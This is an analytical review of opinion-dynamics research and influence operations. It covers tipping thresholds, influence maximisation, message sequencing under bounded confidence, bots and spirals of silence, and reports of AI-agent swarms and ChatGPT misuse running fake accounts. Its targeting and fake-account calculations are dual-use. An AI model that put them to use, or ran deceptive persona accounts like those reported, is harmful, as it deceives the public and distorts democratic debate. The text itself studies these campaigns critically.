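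In simulations of large groups, reported in the supplementary materials, the model's threshold is 24.2 per cent. The threshold rises with memory, from just over 10 per cent when players remember only four encounters to 40 per cent when they remember 100. Players with short memories are easier to switch because they often happen to meet the minority's choice several times in a row. The model differs from that of Xie and colleagues only in how ordinary people decide what to say next, so this difference accounts for the whole gap between their threshold of 10 per cent and the 24 per cent found here.

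Other changes to the rules also move the threshold. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, let people talk in groups instead of pairs, and found that a very small minority can be enough if people are not very inclined to change their views. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) gives 20 to 30 per cent as the typical range in the work of Centola and his collaborators, who say that 25 per cent is not universal. In populations of AI agents, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) found thresholds from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the name.

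### Many voices or one loud one

Whether a campaign should use many voices or repeat one depends partly on how the opinion spreads. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, distinguish two kinds of spread. In a simple contagion, such as the spread of a cold or news of a football score, one source is enough. If each exposure has an independent 2 per cent chance of working, 100 exposures to the same source have an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^100) of working at least once. In a complex contagion, a person adopts only after contact with two or more different sources, so one message from each of two sources may be enough where a hundred from a single source would not be.

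Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might need several sources. Some actions, such as joining a strike, are worthwhile only if others take part. A surprising story is more credible from several people because it is less likely to be made up. Friends who have already joined a movement make it seem legitimate. Excitement also builds up in crowds. Of the four, credibility matters most to someone spreading a political claim, and it depends on the sources looking independent, so an operator has a reason to run many accounts that pose as unrelated people.

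The same requirement changes which networks spread an idea well. A single friendship between two distant circles can carry news across, but it gives the second circle only one source. A complex contagion needs a wide bridge, meaning several ties between the circles. This conclusion depends on the assumption that people never act below their threshold. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) found that long ties speed up the spread when people occasionally act below it. By the same reasoning, a single loud source would then occasionally persuade someone.

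Players in the name game responded to the share of their encounters that were with confederates. They couldn't tell whether they had met a partner before, so if one confederate had taken part in a quarter of all encounters, it would have looked the same to them as confederates making up a quarter of the group. The game therefore doesn't test whether people count sources. In a simulation study by Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, a minority of very active communicators could win at about a tenth the size of a randomly chosen minority.

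### Recruiting a minority or broadcasting a message

An organisation could try to persuade people directly instead of planting or recruiting a minority. *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (Raineri, Ye and Zino, 2026) compares the two approaches in a model where each person has an opinion and a behaviour. People want to behave like their contacts, agree with them, and act in line with their own opinion. Everyone starts with the old behaviour and an opinion fully against the new one.

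Members of a committed minority permanently adopt the new behaviour and opinion. A broadcast replaces everything its targets hear about other people's opinions with a message fully in favour, but they can still choose their own behaviour. Assuming that the broadcast replaces everything they hear about others' opinions is very generous, and is equivalent to a source attention of 1.

Other researchers had used proximity sensors to record a network of 84 people in a Malawian village. On this network, the committed minority had to include about 23 per cent of the people (roughly 19), and the broadcast had to reach about 25 per cent (roughly 21). Both figures assume that an algorithm has chosen the best targets it can find. If everyone in the network were connected to everyone else, the model's formula would give 41 per cent for either method.

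Despite the similar numbers, a broadcast can fail in this model even if it reaches everybody, whereas a large enough committed minority always works. For example, people might give others' opinions a weight of 0.9 and others' behaviour a weight of 1.2, relative to a weight of 1 on consistency between their own opinion and behaviour. A broadcast to the entire village would then raise opinion from 0 to 0.47 on the 0 to 1 scale, but nobody would change their behaviour, because they would still see everyone else doing the old thing.

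Raineri and colleagues have not tested the model experimentally, and they call for controlled experiments. They also assume that the two methods cost the same per person. In practice, getting someone to hear a message costs much less than getting them to commit permanently, though a broadcaster is unlikely to become anyone's only source of opinion.

### From names to political beliefs

A name for a face was useful to players only if it matched another player's. They had no other reason to prefer the old name, and typing "Mary" didn't require them to believe anything about the person pictured. Political opinions differ in all three respects. Someone who opposes a tax may lose money if it passes, but doesn't lose 10 cents, as a player did, each time a stranger disagrees.

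Centola and colleagues examined one of these differences in simulations. A committed minority could still overturn the old name when matching on it was worth twice as much as matching on the new one, and the researchers describe the minority required as only marginally larger. But people in those simulations still gained only by matching. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* comes closer to politics, with a large laboratory experiment in which people's preferences gradually change and they have to weigh them against the pressure to conform. The experiment is about replacing a social norm, though, and that pressure is still part of people's decisions.

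The name game also paired players at random, while people who disagree about politics often have separate social circles. A minority that makes up a quarter of the country may therefore take part in far less than a quarter of the conversations in the camp it needs to convert. Mistry and colleagues found that partisan divisions make it harder for committed people to overturn a consensus. In the name game, no confederates defended the old name, whereas most political positions have committed defenders.

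The results transfer more readily to what people say in public, where they gain by fitting in. Centola and colleagues suggest applying them to standards of civility on Facebook and to China's "50 Cent Party", people whom the government encourages to post anonymously on social media. According to the research they cite, these posters steer conversation towards national pride and away from grievances, which they can do without changing anyone's opinion of the government.

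## Choosing targets and messages, and competing with rivals

A campaign with a limited budget must choose whom to reach and what to tell them, usually while opponents make the same choices. Most sources in the models described so far repeated one position to a fixed audience, and few had a rival.

### Whom to reach

Computer scientists call the problem of choosing targets "influence maximisation". Domingos and Richardson raised it as a marketing problem, in which a company gives free samples to a few people and hopes their friends will adopt the product too. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, formalised it as choosing which k people to win over at the start to produce the most adopters by the end.

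In two models of how opinions spread, people who adopt an opinion never give it up. In the independent cascade model, each new adopter gets one chance to convert each contact, with a fixed probability of success. In the linear threshold model, each person has a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1, and adopts the opinion once the combined influence weights of their contacts who have adopted it reach that threshold.

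A large network has too many possible groups to check them all. For example, 10,748 people can form more than 10^88 groups of 30. Kempe and colleagues proved that finding the best group is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They recommend a greedy method, which picks one person at a time, always choosing whoever adds the most expected adopters to those expected from the earlier picks. This achieves at least about 63 per cent of the spread that the best possible group would produce.

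The guarantee holds because adding targets has diminishing returns. If we flip all the coins in the cascade beforehand, we know which attempts at conversion would succeed. A person then adopts exactly when a chain of successful attempts leads to them from a target. Each target therefore reaches a fixed set of people, and a new target adds only those whom no earlier target reaches, who become fewer as the number of targets grows.

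The figure of 63 per cent follows from diminishing returns. At any stage, adding all k of the ideal targets would raise the total at least to the ideal, so one of them must close at least 1/k of the remaining gap on its own. The greedy pick closes at least as much. After k picks, no more than (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap is left, which is always below 37 per cent.

Kempe and colleagues ran simulations on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers. In the linear threshold model, greedy choice beat picking the people with the most co-author links by about 18 per cent, and picking those closest on average to everybody else by over 40 per cent. Well-connected people are often connected to one another, so a campaign that targets all of them keeps reaching the same audience. This overlap mattered most in a cascade model where each joint paper carried a 10 per cent chance of conversion.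 One well-chosen physicist led almost a quarter of the network to adopt, and further well-connected targets added hardly anyone. With more than 12 targets, picking people at random worked better than picking the well-connected.

The guarantee can fail when thresholds are fixed. If everyone needs two adopting contacts before they adopt, the first target persuades nobody else, but adding a second may start a cascade. The greedy method therefore can't tell a good first pick from a useless one. Kempe and colleagues prove that no efficient method can promise a worthwhile fraction of the best result for every network of this kind, unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. A campaign whose message spreads as a complex contagion therefore can't rely on the 63 per cent guarantee.

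### Placing one account on Twitter

Hunter and Zaman (2018), in *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics*, asked a similar question using a model in which opinions are numbers between 0 and 1. People post at random times, and each reader's opinion moves part of the way towards the one posted. Readers become harder to persuade over time. In one version, a person's opinion is the average of every post they have seen, so the thousandth post has a weight of one thousandth.

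This growing resistance protects people less than anchoring does. As long as responsiveness doesn't fall too fast and influence from some stubborn agent can reach everybody, starting opinions don't affect the expected result, just as in plain averaging.

Hunter and Zaman applied the model to 104,755 Twitter users who discussed Brexit and 40,456 who discussed the French Gilets Jaunes protests. They trained a neural network to score tweets for or against each cause, averaged each user's scores, and treated users who averaged below 0.1 or above 0.9 as stubborn. Then they added one account that always argued in favour and posted at the average rate, and used the greedy method to choose its followers.

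| | Brexit | Gilets Jaunes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (non-stubborn) users | 81,043 | 38,483 |
| Share of them above 0.5 at the start | 7.4% | 73.7% |
| Followers chosen for the account | 100 | 100 |
| Users pushed past 0.5 | 1,197 | 403 |

A hundred followers were enough to move about 1.5 per cent of the ordinary Brexit users past the midpoint of 0.5, and about 1 per cent of those in the French network. Hunter and Zaman suspect the French figure is lower because most users there were already above the midpoint. The average opinion rose fastest over the first hundred or so followers. Choosing targets greedily worked better than the simpler rules they tried, and choosing the most frequent posters worked worst.

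These are predictions on a real network, and nobody measured users' opinions before and after such a campaign. Someone who moves from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a success, so the average opinion could change very little even with 1,197 crossings. Ordinary users in the model have no anchor. The calculation also assumes that the 100 chosen people will follow the account, but a real operator would have to persuade them to.

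How good a target someone is depends on how hard they are to persuade, as well as on their position in the network. In the model of Romero Moreno, Manino and colleagues (2020), *Zealotry and Influence Maximization in the Voter Model*, some people resist one opinion, refusing with probability q whenever they are about to copy it from someone. A campaign for that opinion can divide its budget between these resisters and everyone else.

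A campaign with a small budget should favour people without a bias, and one with a large budget should favour resisters. Suppose a fifth of a well-mixed population resists. If the campaign has the budget for about 5 per cent of everyone's attention, it should spend more per head on resisters only when they refuse less than 36 per cent of the time. If it has the budget for about 17 per cent, that threshold rises to 75 per cent. Diminishing returns explain much of this, because a campaign with a large budget has already won most of the easy converts, and resisters keep winning them back.

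### What to say

In the averaging models, the most extreme message always moves people the most. A source at 1 moves a person at 0.3 further than a source at 0.5 would. This is implausible for most political arguments. Bounded-confidence models avoid it by having people ignore any opinion too far from their own. People meet in pairs in the version by Deffuant and colleagues, while in the version by Hegselmann and Krause, each person moves at every step to the plain average of all opinions, including their own, within a fixed distance of theirs. I'll call this distance their tolerance.

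With a tolerance of 0.2, a source at 1 cannot directly influence anyone below 0.8. It may still influence people below 0.8 indirectly, if those just above 0.8 stay close enough to draw them upwards. Without such intermediaries, repeating the message has no effect on them, however often it is done.

A source can do better by starting closer to its audience's opinion. For example, a person at 0.2 who hears only the source moves to 0.3 if it says 0.4, then to 0.4 if it says 0.5. After six such messages the person is at 0.8, and only then can the source state its real position and be heard. The method is much slower in a crowd. When 99 people share an opinion, the source is one voice in a hundred, so each message moves them by 0.002, and moving them from 0.2 to 0.8 takes 300 messages.

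Hegselmann, König and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Opinion Control*, worked out how a campaigner should exploit this. Their campaign problem has 11 voters with opinions evenly spaced from 0 to 1, each with a tolerance of 0.15. The campaigner wants as many voters as possible between 0.375 and 0.625 on election day, because those voters will choose the middle of three options. Each period the campaigner states one opinion, true or not, and every voter within 0.15 of it takes it at face value.

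Three voters start in the target range. The best possible campaign raises this to six after six periods, and a ten-period campaign can bring all 11 into the range. The ten-period plan opens with a message at 0.35, which is outside the target range but is as far as the voter at 0.2 will listen. It moves that voter to 0.2375, whereas a message at 0.5 would not have moved them. The same message also moves the voter at 0.5 down to 0.4625, so a public statement aimed at one person also affects others. In the best plans that Hegselmann and colleagues could verify, the early messages were always exactly at the edge of some voter's tolerance.

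They found no other pattern. A longer campaign may need a different plan from the first message on. In one randomly generated example, the campaigner could convince five voters in a two-period campaign but only three in a three-period one. Even with just 11 voters, they could not establish the best result for campaigns of seven, eight or nine periods. Under DeGroot averaging with equal weights, the same problem is trivial because everyone adopts the average opinion in the first period.

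The plans are also very sensitive to small errors. One seemed to convince ten voters but convinced only four when the researchers redid the arithmetic without rounding errors. Polling errors are far larger than rounding errors, so no real campaigner could follow such a plan. Hegselmann and colleagues don't claim that their conclusions transfer to actual campaigns. A campaigner would need much less precision to apply the simpler lesson that a message somewhat ahead of its audience can outperform a distant one, though this still depends on people really ignoring distant views. An organisation that can tell different people different things would also avoid the side effects that make public messages so hard to plan.

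A message far from a person's own opinion might push them further away, and some models include this repulsion. In bounded confidence models, a view outside a person's tolerance gets a weight of zero, so their opinion stays where it is. Hunter and Zaman cite some support for this from an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues, in which most participants kept their opinion when they were more confident than their partner. But the finding concerns confidence rather than the distance between opinions, and people who keep their opinion in one exchange could still move away slightly over many. I would treat repulsion as possible but unproven, and not build a forecast on it.

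Even weak repulsion would matter to an extreme campaign, because most of its audience holds opinions far from its own. If a message moves the nearest tenth of the population five points toward the campaign's position and everyone else half a point away, the average moves only 0.05 points toward it. A study could easily detect the five-point gain but miss the half-point loss.

### Two sources pulling in opposite directions

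Now give the source a rival. One source is at 1 and gets a share ε₁ of everyone's outside attention, and the other is at 0 and gets ε₀. Without anchoring, the average stops moving when the two pulls balance:

m* = ε₁ / (ε₁ + ε₀)

With shares of 0.02 and 0.01, the average opinion settles at two-thirds, regardless of where it started. Shares of 0.2 and 0.1 lead to the same average, but faster. In the averaging model, everyone ends up near two-thirds, while in the copying model, about two-thirds of people are in favour at any time.

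Anchoring adds a third pull, towards the original average m₀. The shift is then

m* − m₀ = (1−λ)[ε₁(1 − m₀) − ε₀m₀] / (λ + (1−λ)(ε₁ + ε₀))

which reduces to the single-source formula when ε₀ is zero. For a population that starts evenly balanced, the shifts in percentage points are:

| Attention to the campaign and its rival | λ = 0 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0 | 50 | 14 | 2.2 |
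| 0.02 and 0.01 | 17 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.04 and 0.02 | 17 | 8.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.02 and 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 0.3, a rival half as loud cuts the campaign's shift in half, from 0.022 to 0.011 on the scale from 0 to 1. Each campaign produces nearly the shift it would have produced alone, and the net shift is the difference between the two. Without anchoring, the same rival removes two-thirds of the shift, because only the rival keeps the first campaign from winning everyone over.

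The copying model reaches the same balance on average, but support keeps fluctuating. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* shows that in a well-mixed population with 120 zealots on one side and 60 on the other, average support is two-thirds. With one zealot on each side, every division of the population is about equally likely in the long run. Larger equal groups keep support closer to half, almost regardless of population size. Fifty zealots on each side typically keep it within about five percentage points of half, whether the population is a thousand or a million.

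A few opposed zealots can prevent consensus in a population of any size, but they take a long time to shift opinion to match the ratio between their two sides. If a million people start far from an even split, 50 zealots on each side halve the gap between the starting split and an even one in about 6,900 rounds, or 19 years at one round a day.

Khalil, San Miguel and Toral (2018), in *Zealots in the mean-field noisy voter model*, model people who sometimes change sides spontaneously. When such switches are rare and there are no zealots, the population is almost unanimous for long periods and occasionally flips to the other side. One pair of opposed zealots whom everyone hears is enough to end this pattern, because the pair has the same effect as extra random switching. If one side has more zealots, opinion shifts toward that side. Near-unanimity can persist if the zealots reach only part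 of the population.

Scattered individuals can also oppose a broadcaster. *The Effect of Exogenous Inputs and Defiant Agents on Opinion Dynamics* (Fotouhi and Rabbat, 2012) models a constant push towards one side, such as slanted mass media, against individuals who always hold the opposing view. These individuals make unanimity impossible, and enough of them can cancel the push altogether.

A defender can also change who hears whom, rather than changing opinions directly. Amelkin and Singh (2017), in *Disabling External Influence in Social Networks via Edge Recommendation*, consider an attacker who shifts some users' opinions once in a DeGroot network, and a defender who responds by recommending new contacts. In the earlier example of three people in a line, an attack that raises A's opinion by 0.4 raises the final consensus by 0.1. If the defender introduces A to C, and A starts giving half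 of their attention to C, A's share of influence falls from 25 to 15 per cent and the attack raises the consensus by only 0.06. Finding the best set of introductions is NP-hard, but Amelkin and Singh offer a fast approximate method. Usually only the platform can make such recommendations, and it could use the same method to amplify a campaign.

### Equal parties, unequal networks

Even when two sides have equal numbers and equal influence per person, one can win because of how the contacts between them are arranged. Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019) called this "information gerrymandering", after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party (*Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*).

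In a hypothetical group of six Reds and six Blues, each person can see how three others intend to vote, and three others can see each person's intention. Everybody votes with the majority of the three they see.

- Each Red sees two Reds and one Blue.
- Two of the Blues see three Reds each.
- The other four Blues see only people who started as Blues, and no more than one of the two above.

Only the two exposed Blues switch, so Red wins eight to four. Each party has six views of the other, but Blue's influence is spread too thinly over the Reds to change any votes, while Red's is concentrated on two Blues and changes both their votes. Stewart and Plotkin's general rule is that the advantage goes to the party that doesn't split up its influence and leave its own members open to persuasion.

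The researchers tested this by recruiting more than 2,500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to play a voting game in groups of 24. The software assigned players to parties and controlled whose voting intentions each could see. Players earned money if their party succeeded but also had a reason to agree with the whole group. The arrangement of contacts swayed the vote even when the parties were the same size and every player had the same influence. Zealots or bots in well-chosen positions could increase the bias.

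If both parties arrange the network to their advantage, the group can no longer reach consensus and neither party gets its way, according to the University of Houston's *How Do Social Networks Shape Political Decision-Making?* This differs from two loud sources cancelling each other out, because the players themselves lose by failing to decide.

MIT News reports that the researchers found similar patterns in real networks from the US federal government and eight European legislative bodies. Some of these networks had structures that could skew more than 10 per cent of the vote in the experiments. That figure comes from people playing a game. Legislators have known positions, party discipline and years of acquaintance, any of which could make them less responsive to their contacts' intentions.

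### When an advantage in AI persuasion cancels out

These models can represent a more persuasive AI system as extra source attention, since each minute of a person's time has more effect. Suppose two campaigns each have a share of 0.02 in an evenly divided population, and one adopts an AI system that raises its effective share to 0.03. Opinion moves towards that campaign by 10 points without anchoring and by 1 point at λ = 0.3. If the rival adopts an equally good system, the lead gradually disappears, with half gone after about 11 steps without anchoring and two steps with it. A vote held before then would still reflect some of the lead.

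Giving both sides the same technology helps the one that already has more listeners, as long as people are anchored to some degree. The table shows what happens when shares of 0.02 and 0.01 both double. At λ = 0.3, the larger campaign's shift rises from 1.1 points to 2.0. Without anchoring, the shift stays the same because it depends only on the ratio of the two shares. A rival can't match an advantage that comes from owning the channel, such as a platform's control over which posts people see.

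Two equal and opposed campaigns can move average opinion towards the minority position. If support starts at 80 per cent and λ is 0.3, two such sources with shares of 0.02 each lower the average by 2.6 points, because the source at 0 is further from the starting average than the source at 1.

If people ignore distant views, the two sources may not be competing for the same listeners. With a tolerance of 0.2, a source at 1 reaches only people above 0.8, and a source at 0 reaches only people below 0.2. Each can draw its listeners to the extreme while the average stays at 0.5, so a poll that reported only the average would show no effect from either source.

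## Coordinated fake accounts

In the averaging models, a thousand accounts run by one operator to promote a single position shift opinion exactly as far as one broadcaster with that position, if the accounts together get the same share of everyone's outside attention, such as 2 per cent. Posing as many people helps the operator only if it attracts more attention than the operator could get openly, or if people respond to how many others seem to agree.

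*Static and Dynamic Strategies for Influencing Opinions in Social Networks* (Tarantino, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) models coordinated accounts as a small group of stubborn agents in a bounded-confidence network. It examines how far these agents can shift the average opinion when placed at different points in the network.

In models where people switch sides, the accounts can act as a committed minority, so their number matters directly. The share needed to tip the group in those models mostly ran from about 10 to 25 per cent. A thousand fake accounts would make up a quarter of a forum with 3,000 real members, but an operator would need 3.3 million to make up a quarter of a debate among ten million real people. Small communities are therefore much easier to tip, provided that their regular members listen to the fake accounts as much as to one another.

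Fake accounts can also give people false evidence about what others think. Suppose someone gives a claim a 20 per cent chance of being true and then sees five people endorse it. If each person independently has a 60 per cent chance of endorsing the claim if it is true and a 40 per cent chance if it is false, each endorsement multiplies the odds by 1.5, and all five raise the probability to 66 per cent. But if one operator wrote all five endorsements and would have done so whether or not the claim was true, they provide no evidence, and the probability should stay at 20 per cent.

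Even slight suspicion of coordination greatly weakens the effect. A reader who initially saw a 5 per cent chance that one operator wrote all five posts should raise their belief in the claim to only 34 per cent. But the reader has to be just as sceptical of five honest neighbours, so fake accounts can make real agreement less informative even when they persuade nobody.

### Silence among the outnumbered

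The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in the 1970s that people who feel outnumbered keep quiet. Their side then looks smaller than it is, which silences more of them. She called this the spiral of silence.

*Are social bots a real threat?* (Ross, Pilz and colleagues, 2019) turns the theory into an agent-based model, which simulates each person individually. In the model, people become more or less willing to speak depending on what their contacts say openly. Even without bots, one opinion comes to dominate the conversation, and in 60 to 70 per cent of runs it is the opinion of the most central person in the network.

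The researchers then added bots that always speak for one side. In a highly polarised network, bots making up 2 to 4 per cent of participants could be enough to make their side prevail in two out of three cases, depending on the bots' positions and on how densely people were connected. With an even split and no bots, each side would prevail about half the time, so the bots could raise their side's chances from about half to two thirds.

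A simplified version shows how so few accounts can matter. It has 1,000 people, 500 on each side, who never change their minds. Each person speaks only while their own side has a large enough share of the voices, and the share required varies evenly from 0 to 100 per cent among the people on each side. When the voices are equally divided, 250 people speak on each side and nothing changes. If 30 fake accounts then join one side, it has 280 of the 530 voices, or 52.8 per cent. In the next round, 264 of its real members speak, compared with 236 of their opponents. The number of opponents who speak halves about every 12 rounds.

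The campaign changes no one's opinion, so a poll would find 500 people on each side throughout. But if the operator deletes the accounts after 12 rounds, about 125 opponents are still speaking, compared with 375 people on the other side. This imbalance lasts because each side's share of the voices is just enough to keep the same people talking.

The effect is permanent only if everyone can be intimidated. If a tenth of each side speaks regardless of the balance, the favoured side's share of all voices, including the fake ones, levels off at 62 per cent and falls back to half once the fake accounts are gone. These people play the same role as anchoring does in the averaging model.

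There is some field evidence from Venezuela, where tweets mentioning the president rose by an estimated 33 per cent after Twitter closed accounts that had inflated his apparent popularity. Critical tweets rose more than the rest. Likes for opposition leaders' tweets also rose, by 21 per cent relative to likes for government leaders' tweets. It is more likely that critics felt freer to speak than that people turned against the president, since it is hard to see why closing some accounts would make people dislike him. Other events during those months could also have contributed.

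### Can an account be too persuasive?

Bots tend to have few human contacts and little direct influence on them, yet their messages often spread widely. In *The strength of weak bots*, Keijzer and Mäs (2021) argue that the messages may spread widely because the direct influence is weak.

The model has 144 people arranged in a ring, each linked to the 12 nearest. Each person holds three beliefs, each with three possible variants. At each step, a randomly chosen person tells a random contact about a belief they differ on. The contact adopts it with a probability equal to the share of beliefs the two already have in common. Two people who agree on two of the three beliefs have a two-thirds chance of passing on the third, and people who agree on none cannot influence each other.

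One bot joins them, and its beliefs never change. One of those beliefs is a variant that nobody else holds at the start, which makes it easy to trace. The researchers varied the share of people linked to the bot and the share of all messages that came from it, each from 5 to 95 per cent. They ran each of the 100 combinations 25 times, continuing each run until no further message could change anything, and then counted how many people held the bot's variant.

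More contacts and more messages both made the bot less successful. The equation that Keijzer and Mäs fitted to their results gives roughly these averages:

| | Bot sends 5% of messages | Bot sends 95% of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to 5% of people | 94% adopt | 83% adopt |
| Linked to 95% of people | 87% adopt | 56% adopt |

A very active bot quickly wins its contacts over on all three beliefs. They may then have nothing in common with their other friends, who stop listening to them. A quieter bot changes one belief at a time, and its contacts keep enough in common with their friends to pass that belief on. An active bot's direct contacts were also less likely to hold its special belief at the end. Keijzer and Mäs suggest that people who drop the belief need friends to remind them of it, and an active bot's contacts have fewer friends who hold it.

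The pattern held under almost every change they tried, including networks with less clustering, one-way ties, and messages that went to all of a person's contacts at once. In the one case where it reversed, the bot was linked only to the one-twelfth of the population with the fewest contacts, and a more active bot did slightly better.

I trust the direction of this result more than its size. Even the "weak" bot in the table sends 5 per cent of all messages among 144 people, which is seven or eight times as many as an ordinary person sends. The researchers found the same pattern in a separate test with a bot that sent messages at an ordinary person's rate. Nobody in the model is anchored to an original belief, which helps to explain why even the least effective bot wins over more than half of the population. The runs also have no deadline, whereas a slow bot might not get far before an election.

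The model also has only one bot. A thousand quiet accounts run by one operator for overlapping audiences might together behave like one loud account, and the model doesn't cover that case. Keijzer and Mäs call the effect "a largely untested hypothesis".

*Information Pollution by Social Bots* (2019), which simulates people with limited attention who prefer good content, reaches a different conclusion. It finds that bots do the most damage once they have penetrated a critical fraction of the network, and that this matters more than how attention-grabbing their posts are. Its model measures the average quality of what circulates, which falls as people have more bot contacts, while the model discussed above measures whether people end up holding a particular belief. Both give reason to doubt that a fake account needs well-connected followers. Targeting random users does more damage than targeting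 the best connected in the bot pollution model, and in the other model a bot linked to the least connected half of the population is as effective as one linked to the best connected half.

Bots may be able to influence people without interacting with them directly. In *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction*, Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian model bots that affect people through a recommender system, which learns from the bots' behaviour and then selects content for everyone. Counting replies and reposts between bots and humans would miss this kind of influence.

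### AI swarms and manufactured consensus

In January 2026, *Science* published a warning from 22 researchers, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026). A preprint by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) sets out the argument in more detail. The researchers define a swarm as a large number of AI agents that have persistent identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to the people they interact with.

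Older networks of fake accounts repeated one script, so platforms could find them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. Language models can give thousands of personas different voices and posting habits. They can also fit each persona to a particular community, keep it there for months and adjust its messages based on how people respond.

A swarm of coordinated fake accounts would show people in many separate communities what looked like independent agreement. Schroeder and colleagues call this synthetic consensus, and expect that a swarm could create the illusion of a majority within days. They say people update their opinions based on what their peers seem to think. A swarm would also damage the "wisdom of crowds", which depends on independent judgements.

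In their preprint, Schroeder and colleagues cite experimental support for the first part of the argument. In some of the studies, language models cheaply produced falsehoods that readers rated as more human-like than text by humans, and propagandists who used generative tools increased their output without losing credibility. In others, AI-written arguments shifted deeply held beliefs in the laboratory.

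The rest is a forecast. The article reports no experiment in which a swarm entered a real community, created a false impression of the majority view and changed what members believed. The preprint calls swarms an "imminent development" and predicts that human operators will keep steering them in the near term. It also overstates one step in the argument by saying that people update their beliefs on perceived norms and not on evidence. Most people presumably use both, and judging by the anchored models, many of them would barely change their views in response to either.

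How much AI will help these campaigns depends largely on why earlier ones achieved so little. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that field experiments have found small attitude shifts, if any, and they blame the expensive labour, blunt messages and slow learning of manual campaigns. AI removes those limits. But if earlier campaigns failed because people hold firmly to their political opinions, or because the posts mostly reached people who already agreed, cheaper and better posts will make much less difference.

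### From the 2016 campaign to AI-run accounts

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran fake American accounts on Twitter before the 2016 US presidential election. Eady and colleagues studied the accounts' effects in 2023. Drawing on that study, Schroeder and colleagues report that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the agency's content, and that researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout.

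Exposure was so concentrated that an average user in the top 1 per cent saw about 230 times as much of the material as an average user outside it. For nearly everyone else, the campaign's source attention was close to zero. The finding rules out a large direct shift in opinion among the people studied, but the campaign could still have had an effect too small for a survey to detect, or one that never passed through Twitter. This is the best available evidence on how a large fake-account campaign affected opinion.

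An earlier study also found no direct influence, but it is weaker evidence because, as Keijzer and Mäs point out, it included very few people linked to the agency's accounts and took place a year after the election. They also argue that studies of direct contacts can miss people who pick up a message second-hand. That objection is fair, but it would apply to any campaign whose direct effects were too small to find.

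By 2023, operators of fake accounts were using language models to write posts. The Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT, mostly to promote suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites. Software for detecting AI-written text could not tell these accounts from human ones, but their patterns of coordination still made them identifiable. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, also looks for patterns across users, topics and time instead of judging posts one by one. In data from the 2024 US presidential election, he found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity.

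The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarises a September 2026 *New York Times* investigation into campaigns in which AI agents did nearly all the work. US officials and security experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. The operators had modified freely available Chinese models. The agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, posted political content and coordinated the messages.

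One of the Israeli firms, IntelEye, used agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek to run about 1,000 accounts before the Israeli elections. The accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The company's co-founder, Maor Sellek, told the newspaper that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts but only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments were not very successful at boosting engagement. He described the project as defensive research. IntelEye has a reason to play down its effects, so his statements aren't strong evidence that the accounts failed. But the investigation, as summarised, contains no evidence that they changed anyone's opinion.

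These campaigns show that agents can now run large groups of accounts with little human help, which confirms part of the forecast by Schroeder and colleagues. They are not evidence for or against the claim that people mistake such accounts for a majority and change their views to match.

### Fake accounts against real outlets

OpenAI's October 2026 report on Russian and Iranian operations allows a rough comparison between fake accounts and other methods. OpenAI rates operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far material spreads from where the operators first posted it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives the ratings.

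The Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles in real publications under seven invented bylines and produced batches of social media comments. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the comments drew few likes, views or replies, while one of the publications had nearly two million Facebook followers. OpenAI rated an earlier network of fake accounts, described in its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, only 1 because the network stayed on a single platform and showed no sign of spreading further.

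OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5, the highest rating it has given. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of these events took place. After a Polish news report about the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

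Bot Mutiny reports OpenAI's observation that, among the 30 covert operations the company has exposed in two and a half years, those that get their material into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This fits the models, in which an account has no effect until somebody gives it weight, because an established outlet already has an audience that gives it weight.

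The ratings measure where material spread and who reacted to it, not whether readers believed it. OpenAI also sees only operations that used its own models and that it caught. Operators' internal reports are a poor guide to their influence because operators exaggerate. OpenAI found that the Russian group had claimed credit for events it had nothing to do with.

OpenAI says that AI made some of the work in these operations easier, but that they still "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. AI mattered more to the Iranians. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago a similar Iranian group would have struggled to write publishable English articles.

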